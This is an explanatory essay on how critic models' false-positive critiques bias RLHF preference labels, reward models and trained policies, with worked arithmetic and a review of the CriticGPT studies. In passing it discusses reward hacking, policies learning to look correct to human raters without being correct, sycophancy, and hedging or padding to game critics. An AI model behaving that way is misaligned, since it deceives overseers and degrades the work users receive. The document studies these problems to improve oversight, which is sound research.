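# How false-positive critiques distort preference labels and the policies trained on them

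## Critics, raters, reward models and the two kinds of labelling error

Developers train large language models partly on comparisons in which a rater, either a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. Comparing answers gets harder as they grow longer and more technical. One remedy is a critic, a model that reads an answer and writes a critique listing its supposed flaws. Critics find many real flaws, but they also report flaws that the answer does not have, such as a bug in code that runs correctly. These mistaken reports are called false-positive critiques. If the rater believes one, a correct answer can lose the comparison, and the wrong label goes into the training data with the correct ones.

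### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the usual method to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers until it responds to instructions instead of continuing the text. Researchers then call this model the policy, and the rest of the training changes its behaviour.

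The policy next writes two or more answers to each of many prompts. A rater, a person who labels outputs, picks the better answer, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Most people can choose between two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one.

Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. It is usually a language model with its output layer removed and a new one in its place that produces a single number, the score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the assumption that ties scores to labels, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

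P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time, and when the gap is large, the higher-scoring answer is predicted to win almost every time. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that winners are correct more often than losers. Any other feature that separates winners from losers can affect the scores in the same way.

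In the last step the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting model. The penalty is needed because the score only approximates quality. Liu and colleagues write the true value of an answer as the score plus an error term. They note that optimisation does not sample this error evenly and can concentrate on answers where the reward model is most mistaken, including kinds that were rare in the labelled data, which they call reward hacking. A reward model can therefore predict held-out labels well and still be a poor target for optimisation.

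Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry–Luce assumption but trains the policy on the preference labels themselves, so a wrong label affects the policy directly.

### AI judges and automatic checkers

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers have a model, called a judge, do the rater's work. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the rest of the training loop can stay the same. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and an AI evaluator later chooses between pairs of answers.

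Switching from human to AI feedback changes the kind of labelling error as well as the cost. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and describes AI feedback as the reverse. Tired raters make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single AI judge with a bias against a certain coding style may apply it in every comparison.

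When a program can check answers, developers can train models without preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker compares a final answer with an answer key, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. For each group of answers to the same prompt, a common algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer but accepts others in the group, the correct answer's reward falls below the average, and training makes that answer less likely.

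This loop needs no critic or reward model, but it is relevant to critics because it shows what a policy does when correct work gets a low score. In simple tasks, researchers can compute the true answer and so measure the damage exactly. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) chose decimal arithmetic for this reason in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

### Why raters were given help

Raters miss some errors in model outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. Training raised human approval by 9.4% on question answering, with a general reward model, and by 14.3% on programming, but correctness barely changed. Human evaluators also accepted a larger share of the wrong outputs after training, because the policies had become better at looking right.

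Researchers proposed critics to address that weakness. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to criticise summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code with a critic named CriticGPT.

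AI assistance can mislead people when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on 122 items where confidence was low, participants who saw an AI model's suggestion adopted it 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Similarly, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checking facts who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the examples the assistant got wrong. Both experiments tested assistants that offer an answer or a verdict, which is a stronger nudge than a list of flaws, so neither result applies directly to critics. The comparable measure for a critic is the deference rate, which is how often a rater or judge follows the critic when it flags only one of two answers.

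### A correct function that loses

In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the last n items of a list, or the whole list if it has fewer than n items, where n is zero or more. The policy writes two answers.

```python
# Answer A
def last_n(items, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]

# Answer B
def last_n(items, n):
    if n > len(items):
        return items
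    return items[-n:]
```

Answer A is correct. Answer B fails when n is 0, because Python evaluates `items[-0:]` as `items[0:]` and returns the entire list. The critic doesn't comment on B, but writes of A, "If n is larger than the list, the slice raises an IndexError." This is false, because Python trims a slice that runs past the edge of a list instead of raising an error. Running A once on a short list would show that the claim is wrong. But the claim sounds plausible, and B contains the check that A supposedly lacks, so a rater with many tasks to finish marks B as better.

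The preference label is now "B over A". The reward model's training data contains only the prompt, the two answers and the winner, not the critique or the rater's reason. In this pair, the winning answer checks the list's length and the losing answer handles zero.

### Names for the errors

Answer A is a case of wrongful rejection, in which a correct output is marked wrong or ranked too low. Answer B is a case of wrongful acceptance, in which a wrong output is marked correct or ranked too high. A pairwise comparison can produce both errors at once, because ranking one answer lower means ranking the other higher. An automatic checker marks each answer separately, so it can make either error without the other.

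A "positive" is a detected flaw for a critic but a pass for a verifier, which is any automatic checker or judge that passes or fails answers. Wrongly faulting a correct answer is therefore a false positive for a critic and a false negative for a verifier.

| The answer is | The critic | Critic's error | Result if the rater follows the critic | Name in research on verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
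| Correct | reports a flaw | False positive | Wrongful rejection | False negative |
| Wrong | reports no flaw | False negative | Wrongful acceptance | False positive |

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, follow the verifier convention, counting a correct program that a model calls defective as a false negative. They gave five language models correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also required an explanation and a proposed fix. This matters for critics because their task is to explain what is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses the terms the same way. Rule-based checkers that reject valid mathematical answers produce false negatives, and model judges that credit wrong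 solutions produce false positives.

A false-positive critique does not always cause a wrongful rejection. The rater may check the claim and dismiss it. Or the answer may be wrong for another reason, in which case the low mark is right even though the critique is false.

A critique can be unhelpful without being a false positive. A nitpick is true but too trivial to matter to the answer's quality, such as a complaint that answer A lacks a comment explaining its purpose. McAleese and colleagues asked their raters separately whether a critique contained a "NITPICK" and whether it contained a "FAKE PROBLEM". Model judges make both kinds of complaint. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that they rejected correct code over elements they could not see but that did exist, for instance in the standard Java library, and over issues unrelated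 to whether the code worked. Either kind can make a correct answer lose a comparison. Running the code exposes an invented bug, but dealing with a nitpick requires judging how much it matters.

### Random and systematic error

A second distinction, between random and systematic error, affects whether a policy can learn anything from the mistakes. Egashira and colleagues call a checker's error random when, among answers of equal true correctness, it does not depend on the question or the output. A critic that reported nonexistent bugs in one correct answer out of ten, with no pattern, would make random errors. A systematic error depends on some property of the output. If the critic falsely reported an IndexError for every slice without a length check, the unchecked slice could be called a trigger feature, meaning a property unrelated to correctness that makes a false-positive critique, or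 a wrongful rejection, more likely.

Random error narrows the gap between the average reward of correct answers and that of wrong ones, but does not reverse it as long as the rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection add up to less than one. Because random error affects all styles equally, a policy cannot exploit it by changing its style. When the error is systematic, meaning that it depends on some feature of the answer, the policy can raise its reward by adding or dropping that feature.

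Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, with random errors mostly slowing learning. Most of their evidence comes from automatic checkers and judges that score answers directly. Preference labels affect the policy through a reward model, which may smooth over an error or spread it to answers that no critic saw, so the conclusion applies to critics only by analogy.

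### What a policy might learn

If false-positive critiques are systematic and raters often believe them, three effects on the policy seem plausible. All three are hypotheses.

The policy might hedge by qualifying, softening or withholding claims it could have stated correctly and plainly, because a vague claim gives a critic less to contradict. Liu and colleagues reprint two answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, to a question about who the South African president is. The losing answer was "Jacob Zuma". The winner named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should verify the answer with recent sources. The rater chose correctly, because Ramaphosa was the right name, but a reward model cannot learn from this pair alone whether the name or the caveat earned the preference. Correct labels can therefore also encourage hedging, and any test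 of the hypothesis has to separate the critic's effect from hedging that would arise without it.

Defensive verbosity is text or code added to prevent objections without making the answer more correct. The length check in answer B is a small example. Here too, critics may not be the cause, because Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF, with or without critics.

The policy might also learn to avoid features that trigger false critiques. How much this matters depends on the feature. A policy that stops using a certain heading style loses nothing, and may learn the task as well as it would have with a perfect checker. But users are worse off if the policy gives up a sound programming idiom or stops answering a class of questions directly.

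A fourth possible outcome is that the policy only learns correctness a little more slowly, because correct labels outnumber the distorted ones and the penalty on drift keeps the policy near its starting point. Telling these outcomes apart would require a full comparison. McAleese and colleagues described the ideal one, in which developers train policies with and without critic assistance for the raters and compare the code those policies write. They judged it too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, while warning that critics might introduce consistent new biases into the labels. No published experiment appears to have followed an invented flaw from the critique through to a finished policy. Each of the following cases tests part of that chain: whether raters believe the critic, what a reward model learns from the labels, or how a policy changes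 when correct answers lose comparisons.

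## A worked example: one wrong flag followed from the critic to the policy

Until someone runs that experiment, we can use arithmetic to show how an error would pass from each step to the next. Suppose that two programs, A and B, both fully meet their specification. B does the same work as A but adds length checks, type checks and comments that never change the result, an example of defensive verbosity. A rater working without a critic picks A with probability p = 0.60 because she slightly prefers shorter code.

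Now a critic reads both programs and "flags" a program when its critique reports at least one flaw. Since both programs are correct, every flag is a false positive. The critic flags A with probability a = 0.30 and, independently, B with probability b = 0.10, perhaps because B's extra checks leave fewer apparent flaws to report. All of these numbers are invented, and only the way they change from step to step matters.

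### From flags to labels

The critic affects the comparison only when it flags exactly one program. If it flags neither or both, the rater has no new reason to favour either and still picks A 60% of the time. If it flags one, she follows the flag with probability d, the deference rate, and picks the unflagged program. Otherwise she ignores the flag and decides as she would have without the critic.

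| The critic flags | Probability | Chance that the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|
| neither program | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| both programs | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| only A | a(1−b) = 0.27 | 0.60(1−d) |
| only B | b(1−a) = 0.07 | 0.60(1−d) + d |

Weighting each row by its probability gives p′, the chance that the rater prefers A once she has the critic's help:

p′ = p[1 − d(a(1−b) + b(1−a))] + d·b(1−a)

With the numbers above, this comes to 0.60 − 0.134d. A rater who follows half of the lone flags prefers A with probability 0.533, and one who follows all of them does so with probability 0.466. The preference reverses at a deference rate just under 0.75. Past that point, most labels favour the padded program, even though neither program has a flaw and the rater would usually prefer A without the flag.

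Raters side with the critic at a rate higher than d, because some of them would have made the same choice anyway. At d = 0.5, a rater who sees a flag on A alone picks B 70% of the time, because she follows the flag half the time and otherwise picks B at her usual rate of 40%. An experiment therefore needs a group of raters without the critic to estimate d.

If the critic flags both programs at the same rate of 0.20, it makes as many false reports in total as before. But p′ is then 0.60 − 0.032d, which stays above one half at every deference rate and falls only to 0.568 when the rater always defers. The reason is easier to see if L stands for the probability of a lone flag and the formula measures the distance from an even split:

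p′ − ½ = (p − ½)(1 − dL) + d(b − a)/2

The first term is the rater's own preference, reduced by lone flags. The second shifts the preference towards whichever program the critic flags less often. If the critic flags both programs at the same rate, the second term is zero. Two independent flags with equal rates produce a lone flag at most half the time, so the rater's margin is at most halved. With a fully deferential rater, a critic that falsely flagged half of all correct programs, whatever their style, would still leave A ahead at 0.55. A critic that flagged a quarter of plain programs and no padded ones would put A behind at 0.45, despite making far fewer false flags.

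Collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about a different bias, the possible effect of stressful working conditions on raters' preferences. Their paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data on raters. Its algebra applies here too. If a biasing condition shifts the preference by δ in a fraction f of the comparisons, the average shift is fδ, however many comparisons there are. So if developers showed critiques to raters in only a fifth of comparisons, a fully deferential workforce would prefer A with probability 0.573 overall.

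They also point out that errors shared between raters make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much independent evidence as 48 raters. A single critic advising a whole workforce could produce similar correlation. This would not change the average shift, but it would make the shift harder to detect. A check on agreement between raters would also miss the error, because raters who all believed the same false flag would agree with one another.

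### From labels to rewards, and from rewards to the policy

The reward model turns these preferences into scores. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference between the two scores gives the log odds of the preference:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p′ / (1 − p′)]

A preference of 0.60 becomes a reward gap of 0.405 in A's favour. At d = 0.5 the gap shrinks to 0.132, and at d = 1 it is −0.136, so the reward model scores the padded program higher. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction.

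For the last step, let s be the share of the time that the policy writes A, s₀ that share before training, and β the weight on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty (the τ of the previous section). With two possible answers, training maximises

s·r(A) + (1−s)·r(B) − β[s·ln(s/s₀) + (1−s)·ln((1−s)/(1−s₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

ln[s/(1−s)] = ln[s₀/(1−s₀)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

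The log odds of writing A therefore equal their old value plus the reward gap divided by β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same form of solution for any number of answers, with each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

Dividing by β has a large effect because β is usually small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.1. It shows that with two answers, the optimum raises each answer's share of the preferences to the power 1/β, which is the 10th to the 100th power for those values. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the trained policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

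If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the critic's false flags have these effects:

| Deference rate d | Preference for A (p′) | Reward gap | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | +0.405 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.533 | +0.132 | 79% | over 99.99% |
| 0.75 | 0.4995 | −0.002 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.466 | −0.136 | 20% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0.1 the policy responds gradually to the false flags. Moving the labels by less than seven points, from 0.600 to 0.533, lowers the plain style's share by 19 points, and full deference turns a policy that almost always writes plainly into one that pads four times out of five. At β = 0.01 the false flags have almost no effect until they outweigh the rater's own preference, and then the policy switches almost completely to padding. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that in the limiting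 case, with no penalty, the optimal policy gives only the top-scoring answer, however small its lead.

This sharpening also helps when labeling errors are random, because a policy that exaggerates the majority view filters out errors much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree in 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of the disagreement is probably random. But sharpening makes a critic's bias hard to notice while the bias is weak, and harmful once it is strong enough to decide the majority.

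The starting model also limits the damage. If it writes the plain program 90% of the time, then at β = 0.1 and full deference the trained policy still writes it 70% of the time. The critic multiplies the odds of plain code by the same factor as before, but the odds start much higher.

Real training data has many plain and padded answers to each prompt, and the critic's effect will be stronger in some pairs than in others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) covers this case. Its subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the algebra applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Under a strong penalty, training makes the feature more common when answers that have it score higher on average. If the reward model fits the labels exactly, this happens when, across pairs in which only one answer has the feature,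 the average log odds of that answer winning are positive.

Because the average is over log odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose that padding wins with probability 0.534 in nine pairs out of ten, as it does with a fully deferential rater. In the tenth pair, the padding makes the program so unwieldy that the padded version wins only 10% of the time. The average log odds are then about −0.10, and training would reduce padding even though the critic tilted 90% of the comparisons towards it. A policy therefore won't necessarily learn a bias that is present in most of the labels.

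Shapira and colleagues also tested the step from reward to behaviour. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers to each prompt from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. The experiment did not include a critic, but it supports the assumption that a policy optimised against a reward model moves in the direction of the reward gap.

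### When the padded answer is wrong

Critics also catch real flaws. Now suppose A is still plain and correct, but B is padded and wrong. The critic still falsely flags A 30% of the time, and it finds B's bug half the time. It flags only B with probability 0.35 and only A with probability 0.15, so when it flags just one program, that program is B 70% of the time.

If the rater defers fully to the critic, the effect on her labels depends on how accurate she is without it. If she would pick the correct program with probability 0.55 on her own, the critic raises this to 0.625. If she would pick it with probability 0.90, the critic lowers it to 0.80. Full deference improves her labels when her own accuracy is below 0.70, the accuracy of a lone flag, and makes them worse when it is above.

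In this example, the critic's harm to correctness is much smaller than its harm to style by the time it reaches the policy. A preference of 0.80 for the correct program is still strong. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either program would write the wrong one less than once in a million times, so the labels the critic led the expert rater to get wrong have almost no effect on the policy. The bias between two correct programs does more damage because the rater's own preference there was weak, and a modest push could reverse it.

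Together, the two comparisons show how a critic can make a policy both more accurate and more padded. Suppose the starting model writes three programs equally often: plain and correct, padded and correct, and padded and wrong. The reward model learns from comparisons of the plain program with each of the other two, and the rater can barely tell that the wrong one is wrong. At β = 0.1 the trained policies would be as follows.

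| Program | Share without a critic | Share with the critic, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 87% | 20% |
| Padded and correct | 2% | 80% |
| Padded and wrong | 12% | 0.1% |

Wrong programs almost disappear, so a developer who measured only correctness would call the critic a success. But padding rises from about 13% of outputs to 80%. In this example, the policy improves as McAleese and colleagues hoped, but it also gains a new bias of the kind they warned about.

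### Pass-or-fail rewards

A developer could also use a critic in place of an automatic checker, by giving 0 to every answer that the critic flags and 1 to the rest. Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ρ⁺ the rate of wrongful acceptance and ρ⁻ the rate of wrongful rejection. If these rates depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)·r*

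A wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is the factor in brackets, called Youden's index, J. As Gupta and Joshi explain, the constant ρ⁺ drops out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, so J measures how much of the signal remains. A perfect checker has J = 1. One that wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 50% of wrong ones has J = 0.3, so it still rewards correctness, but more weakly.

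*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how random error of this kind affects training with the common group-relative algorithm. Correct answers gain probability when J is positive, neither correct nor wrong answers gain systematically when J is zero, and wrong answers come to dominate when J is negative. The paper estimates that at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point.

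Their result that noisy and clean training reach the same optimum holds only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the optimum depends on J, because training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). If the policy starts with even odds and β = 0.1, it ends up correct almost always at J = 1, about 95% of the time at J = 0.3, and 73% at J = 0.1.

The formula fails when the error rates depend on style. The critic from the earlier comparisons flags 30% of plain correct programs, 10% of padded correct ones and half of the wrong ones, so the expected rewards are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. Both kinds of correct program earn more than the wrong one, so the policy learns to write correct programs, but it also learns to pad them. If it starts with equal probability on all three kinds and β = 0.1, about 87% of its outputs would be padded and correct, 12% plain and correct, and under 2% wrong.

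Correcting for the average error rate doesn't help with this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes subtracting ρ⁺ from each reward and dividing by J, which recovers the true reward on average if the rates are constant. If plain and padded correct programs are equally common, the average ρ⁻ is 0.20, and the corrected rewards are 0.67 for the plain program and 1.33 for the padded one, when both should be 1. The correction makes the average over correct programs right but widens the gap between the styles. The paper acknowledges that its model assumes error rates that don't vary with the answer, and that real checkers can violate this assumption.

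A policy can also settle on one style even without a biased checker. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the algorithm gradually concentrates on whichever correct approach the model used most at the start. Padding therefore needs the same control as hedging, which is a policy trained from the same starting point without the critic's bias.

### Omissions and claims

So far the critic has favoured padding only because the example made a larger than b. In practice, which is larger should depend on what the critic flags. Some false flags are for a supposed omission, such as a length check that a correct `last_n` function didn't need. Others are for a supposed error, such as a correct date flagged as off by a year.

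Suppose an answer gives the critic n chances to object, and the critic independently raises a false objection at each one with probability q. The critic then flags the answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.02, it flags an answer with 18 chances about 30% of the time and one with 5 chances about 10% of the time, which are the rates assumed for A and B.

For a critic that flags claims, n is the number of claims in the answer. Long, detailed answers are more likely to be flagged, so a policy can lower its risk by saying less or by hedging. If qualifying a claim halves the chance that the critic objects to it, qualifying all 18 claims lowers the chance of a flag from 30% to about 17% without removing any of them. For a critic that flags omissions, n is the number of things the answer could have covered but didn't. Short answers are then more likely to be flagged, and each added check,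 caveat or paragraph leaves the critic one less omission to object to.

The model therefore predicts that critics which mostly flag omissions will make answers longer, and that critics which mostly flag claims will make them shorter and more hedged. This prediction comes from invented numbers, and no experiment has tested it with critics. A critic that flags both might encourage long answers full of qualifications, since these give it the least to flag. Hedges also add words, so a test should count unhedged claims separately from total length.

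Training that rewards factual accuracy without a critic provides some related evidence for the half about claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers, and that the number of claims traded off against accuracy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reduced-budget rerun of another factuality method raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a second set of prompts, while the level of detail fell. That result is harder to interpret because the method's reward favours more claims at any given precision, so the reward formula alone would not predict the loss of detail. Neither result separates false objections from true ones, and a model that drops claims because they were wrong is doing what its developers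 wanted.

### What the arithmetic assumes

It matters little whether the two flags are independent. A critic may well make related errors on two answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight answers, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of it. But the chance of a lone flag on A minus the chance of a lone flag on B is always a − b, whatever the correlation. At full deference, p′ is 0.48 if the critic flags B only when it also flags A, and 0.46 if it never flags both, so the preference reverses in both cases.

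Constant deference is a stronger assumption. A rater who knows the subject may check a flag and dismiss it, while one who doesn't may follow every flag. If the expert rater in the earlier example followed only a fifth of the lone flags, her preference for the correct program would fall from 0.90 to 0.88 instead of 0.80. Her expertise helps less when both programs are correct, because she prefers the plain one only as a matter of taste, and an alleged bug is a good reason to overrule that preference. The model also gives every flag equal weight, though a rater would presumably react more strongly to a reported crash than to a nitpick.

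The programs differ in just one feature, and the calculation assumes that the reward model can detect this feature and fits the preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues describe their own analysis as a similar idealisation, with unlimited labels and a perfect optimiser, and they calculate how much error their result can tolerate. If all of the preferences between plain and padded answers lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a bias of the size found here at full deference is guaranteed to give padding the higher average score only if the reward model's predictions are off by less than about three percentage points on average. A reward model trained on a limited number of noisy comparisons could easily have a larger error. It might then fail to learn the preference for padding, or attribute the padded program's wins to something that accompanies padding, such as length.

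## CriticGPT: what raters did with invented bugs

The arithmetic used invented rates. The closest we have to real rates comes from two OpenAI studies in which paid labelers worked with a critic, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. The models in both are long out of date, so their error rates are poor estimates for today's critics. The studies still show how people behave when a model gives them a list of complaints, some of them false.

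### Eight critiques per summary

In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and asked them to write as many criticisms of the summary as they could. The model wrote some of the summaries, people working honestly wrote others, and the rest came from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Labelers worked alone in half of the conditions, and in the other half they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with a score for how helpful the model predicted it to be. They could adopt a critique as their own with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted.

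The researchers required the model to write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one, so every assisted labeler started with a list of alleged faults. On model-written summaries, assisted labelers found something to criticize 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

Ratings would fall whether the critic exposed real flaws or persuaded labelers of imaginary ones. Saunders and colleagues tested for the second possibility on the deliberately flawed summaries. The writer of each summary recorded the planted flaw, then judged whether other labelers' critiques were valid. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The writers accepted 71% of the assisted critiques as valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

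Assisted labelers wrote many more critiques, but the share that were valid barely changed. They submitted 0.96 valid critiques per summary, against 0.62 without help, which implies about 0.39 invalid ones per summary against 0.23. Invalid critiques therefore rose proportionally at least as much as valid ones. Every summary in the test had a real flaw, so the test did not cover summaries without flaws, the case that matters most here. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a misleading critique of a good output may look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

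Most of the model's critiques were that the summary had left something out. In the previous section's model, this kind of critic favours longer answers. The researchers did not test this because they left training on assisted ratings to future work.

The researchers had first tried critiques on comparisons, the kind of judgement that RLHF usually relies on. They took the combined choice of five unassisted people as the correct answer and checked whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant, and the researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

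### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code, and from imitating human critiques to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that read a question and an answer, quoted passages from the answer and commented on each. Their study is the closest to production labelling of any published study of a critic, because almost all of the questions and answers came from OpenAI's own RLHF pipeline and the contractors came from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT.

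Training followed the usual RLHF steps, with critiques in place of answers:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts subtle bugs, and describes each one as if she had caught it in a code review. She also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made up of her own bug descriptions. She rates each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, and on its overall quality.
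3. The researchers fit a reward model to the overall rankings.
4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

A contractor ranking critiques of ordinary code may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true, or whether every critique has missed something serious, but if she planted a bug herself, she knows at least one correct complaint. Contractors agreed far more often about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it contained a nitpick.

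That pattern of agreement suggests that the method teaches a critic to find bugs more reliably than to avoid unwarranted complaints. The reward model gets a clear signal when a critique catches the planted bug and a noisier one when it adds a trivial or doubtful complaint. Most of the training code also contained a bug, so the critic was seldom trained on programs that deserved no complaint. McAleese and colleagues included some unaltered code, but contractors agreed less about critiques of it, and critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse. A critic trained mainly on broken programs might well report too many flaws in correct ones, but the paper does not measure whether CriticGPT did.

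### The search that lengthens a critique

After training, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which controls how many problems a critique reports. The procedure forces the critic to begin by quoting part of the answer, which commits it to commenting on that part. It samples four critiques that start this way, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each of them to go on with another quotation, sampling four continuations of each. Three rounds of continuation bring the total to 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. From these it picks the critique with the highest value of

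reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

where a highlight is a quoted passage with a comment attached.

As an invented example, suppose that a critique with two highlights has a reward-model score of 1.0, and a longer one with five highlights has a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the procedure picks the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. The bonus for the three extra highlights is the same whether their comments are true or false. Only the reward-model score can count against a false comment, and it can do so only as well as the model's training on the contractors' rankings allows.

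Each extra comment in a critique could name a real bug or an invented one. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. The modifier therefore trades precision (the share of a critic's complaints that are true) against recall (the share of real bugs it catches). The researchers tried four settings, which produced between two and five highlights on average, and used the four-highlight setting as the standard CriticGPT. They did not know which setting would produce the best labels for RLHF.

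The forced quotations also complicate the previous section's arithmetic, which depended on the critic flagging only one of two answers. A critic that has to comment on every answer will flag both, whether or not they are correct, and the rater then has to compare two lists of complaints. Any bias would come from how many complaints each style of answer attracts and how serious they sound.

### What the contractors kept and deleted

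McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare critiques of code that contained naturally occurring bugs, meaning bugs that ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught. The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person working alone 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also gives a figure of 63%, but for a comparison between CriticGPT's critiques and ChatGPT's.

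All of the code in these comparisons was faulty, and the contractors saw a description of the known bug while they rated the critiques. The preference rates therefore show that CriticGPT was good at criticising faulty programs, but not how it treated correct ones.

The same limit applies to the rates of invented bugs, because the researchers also measured those on faulty code. Human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than model critiques. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless called the absolute rate for their method "still quite high".

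The teams started from a critique that CriticGPT had already filled in. Contractors often deleted its comments, so they didn't accept everything they saw, but they also often kept comments word for word. They edited comments or added new ones less often. Keeping a comment is harder to interpret, because a contractor might have checked it or might have had no reason to doubt it. But the teams' critiques contained more invented bugs than those of people working alone, so contractors probably failed to catch some of CriticGPT's false comments.

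These reviewers also worked in good conditions. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They were also writing the critiques themselves, which gave them a reason to read every comment. A rater who only chooses the better of two answers has less reason to do so.

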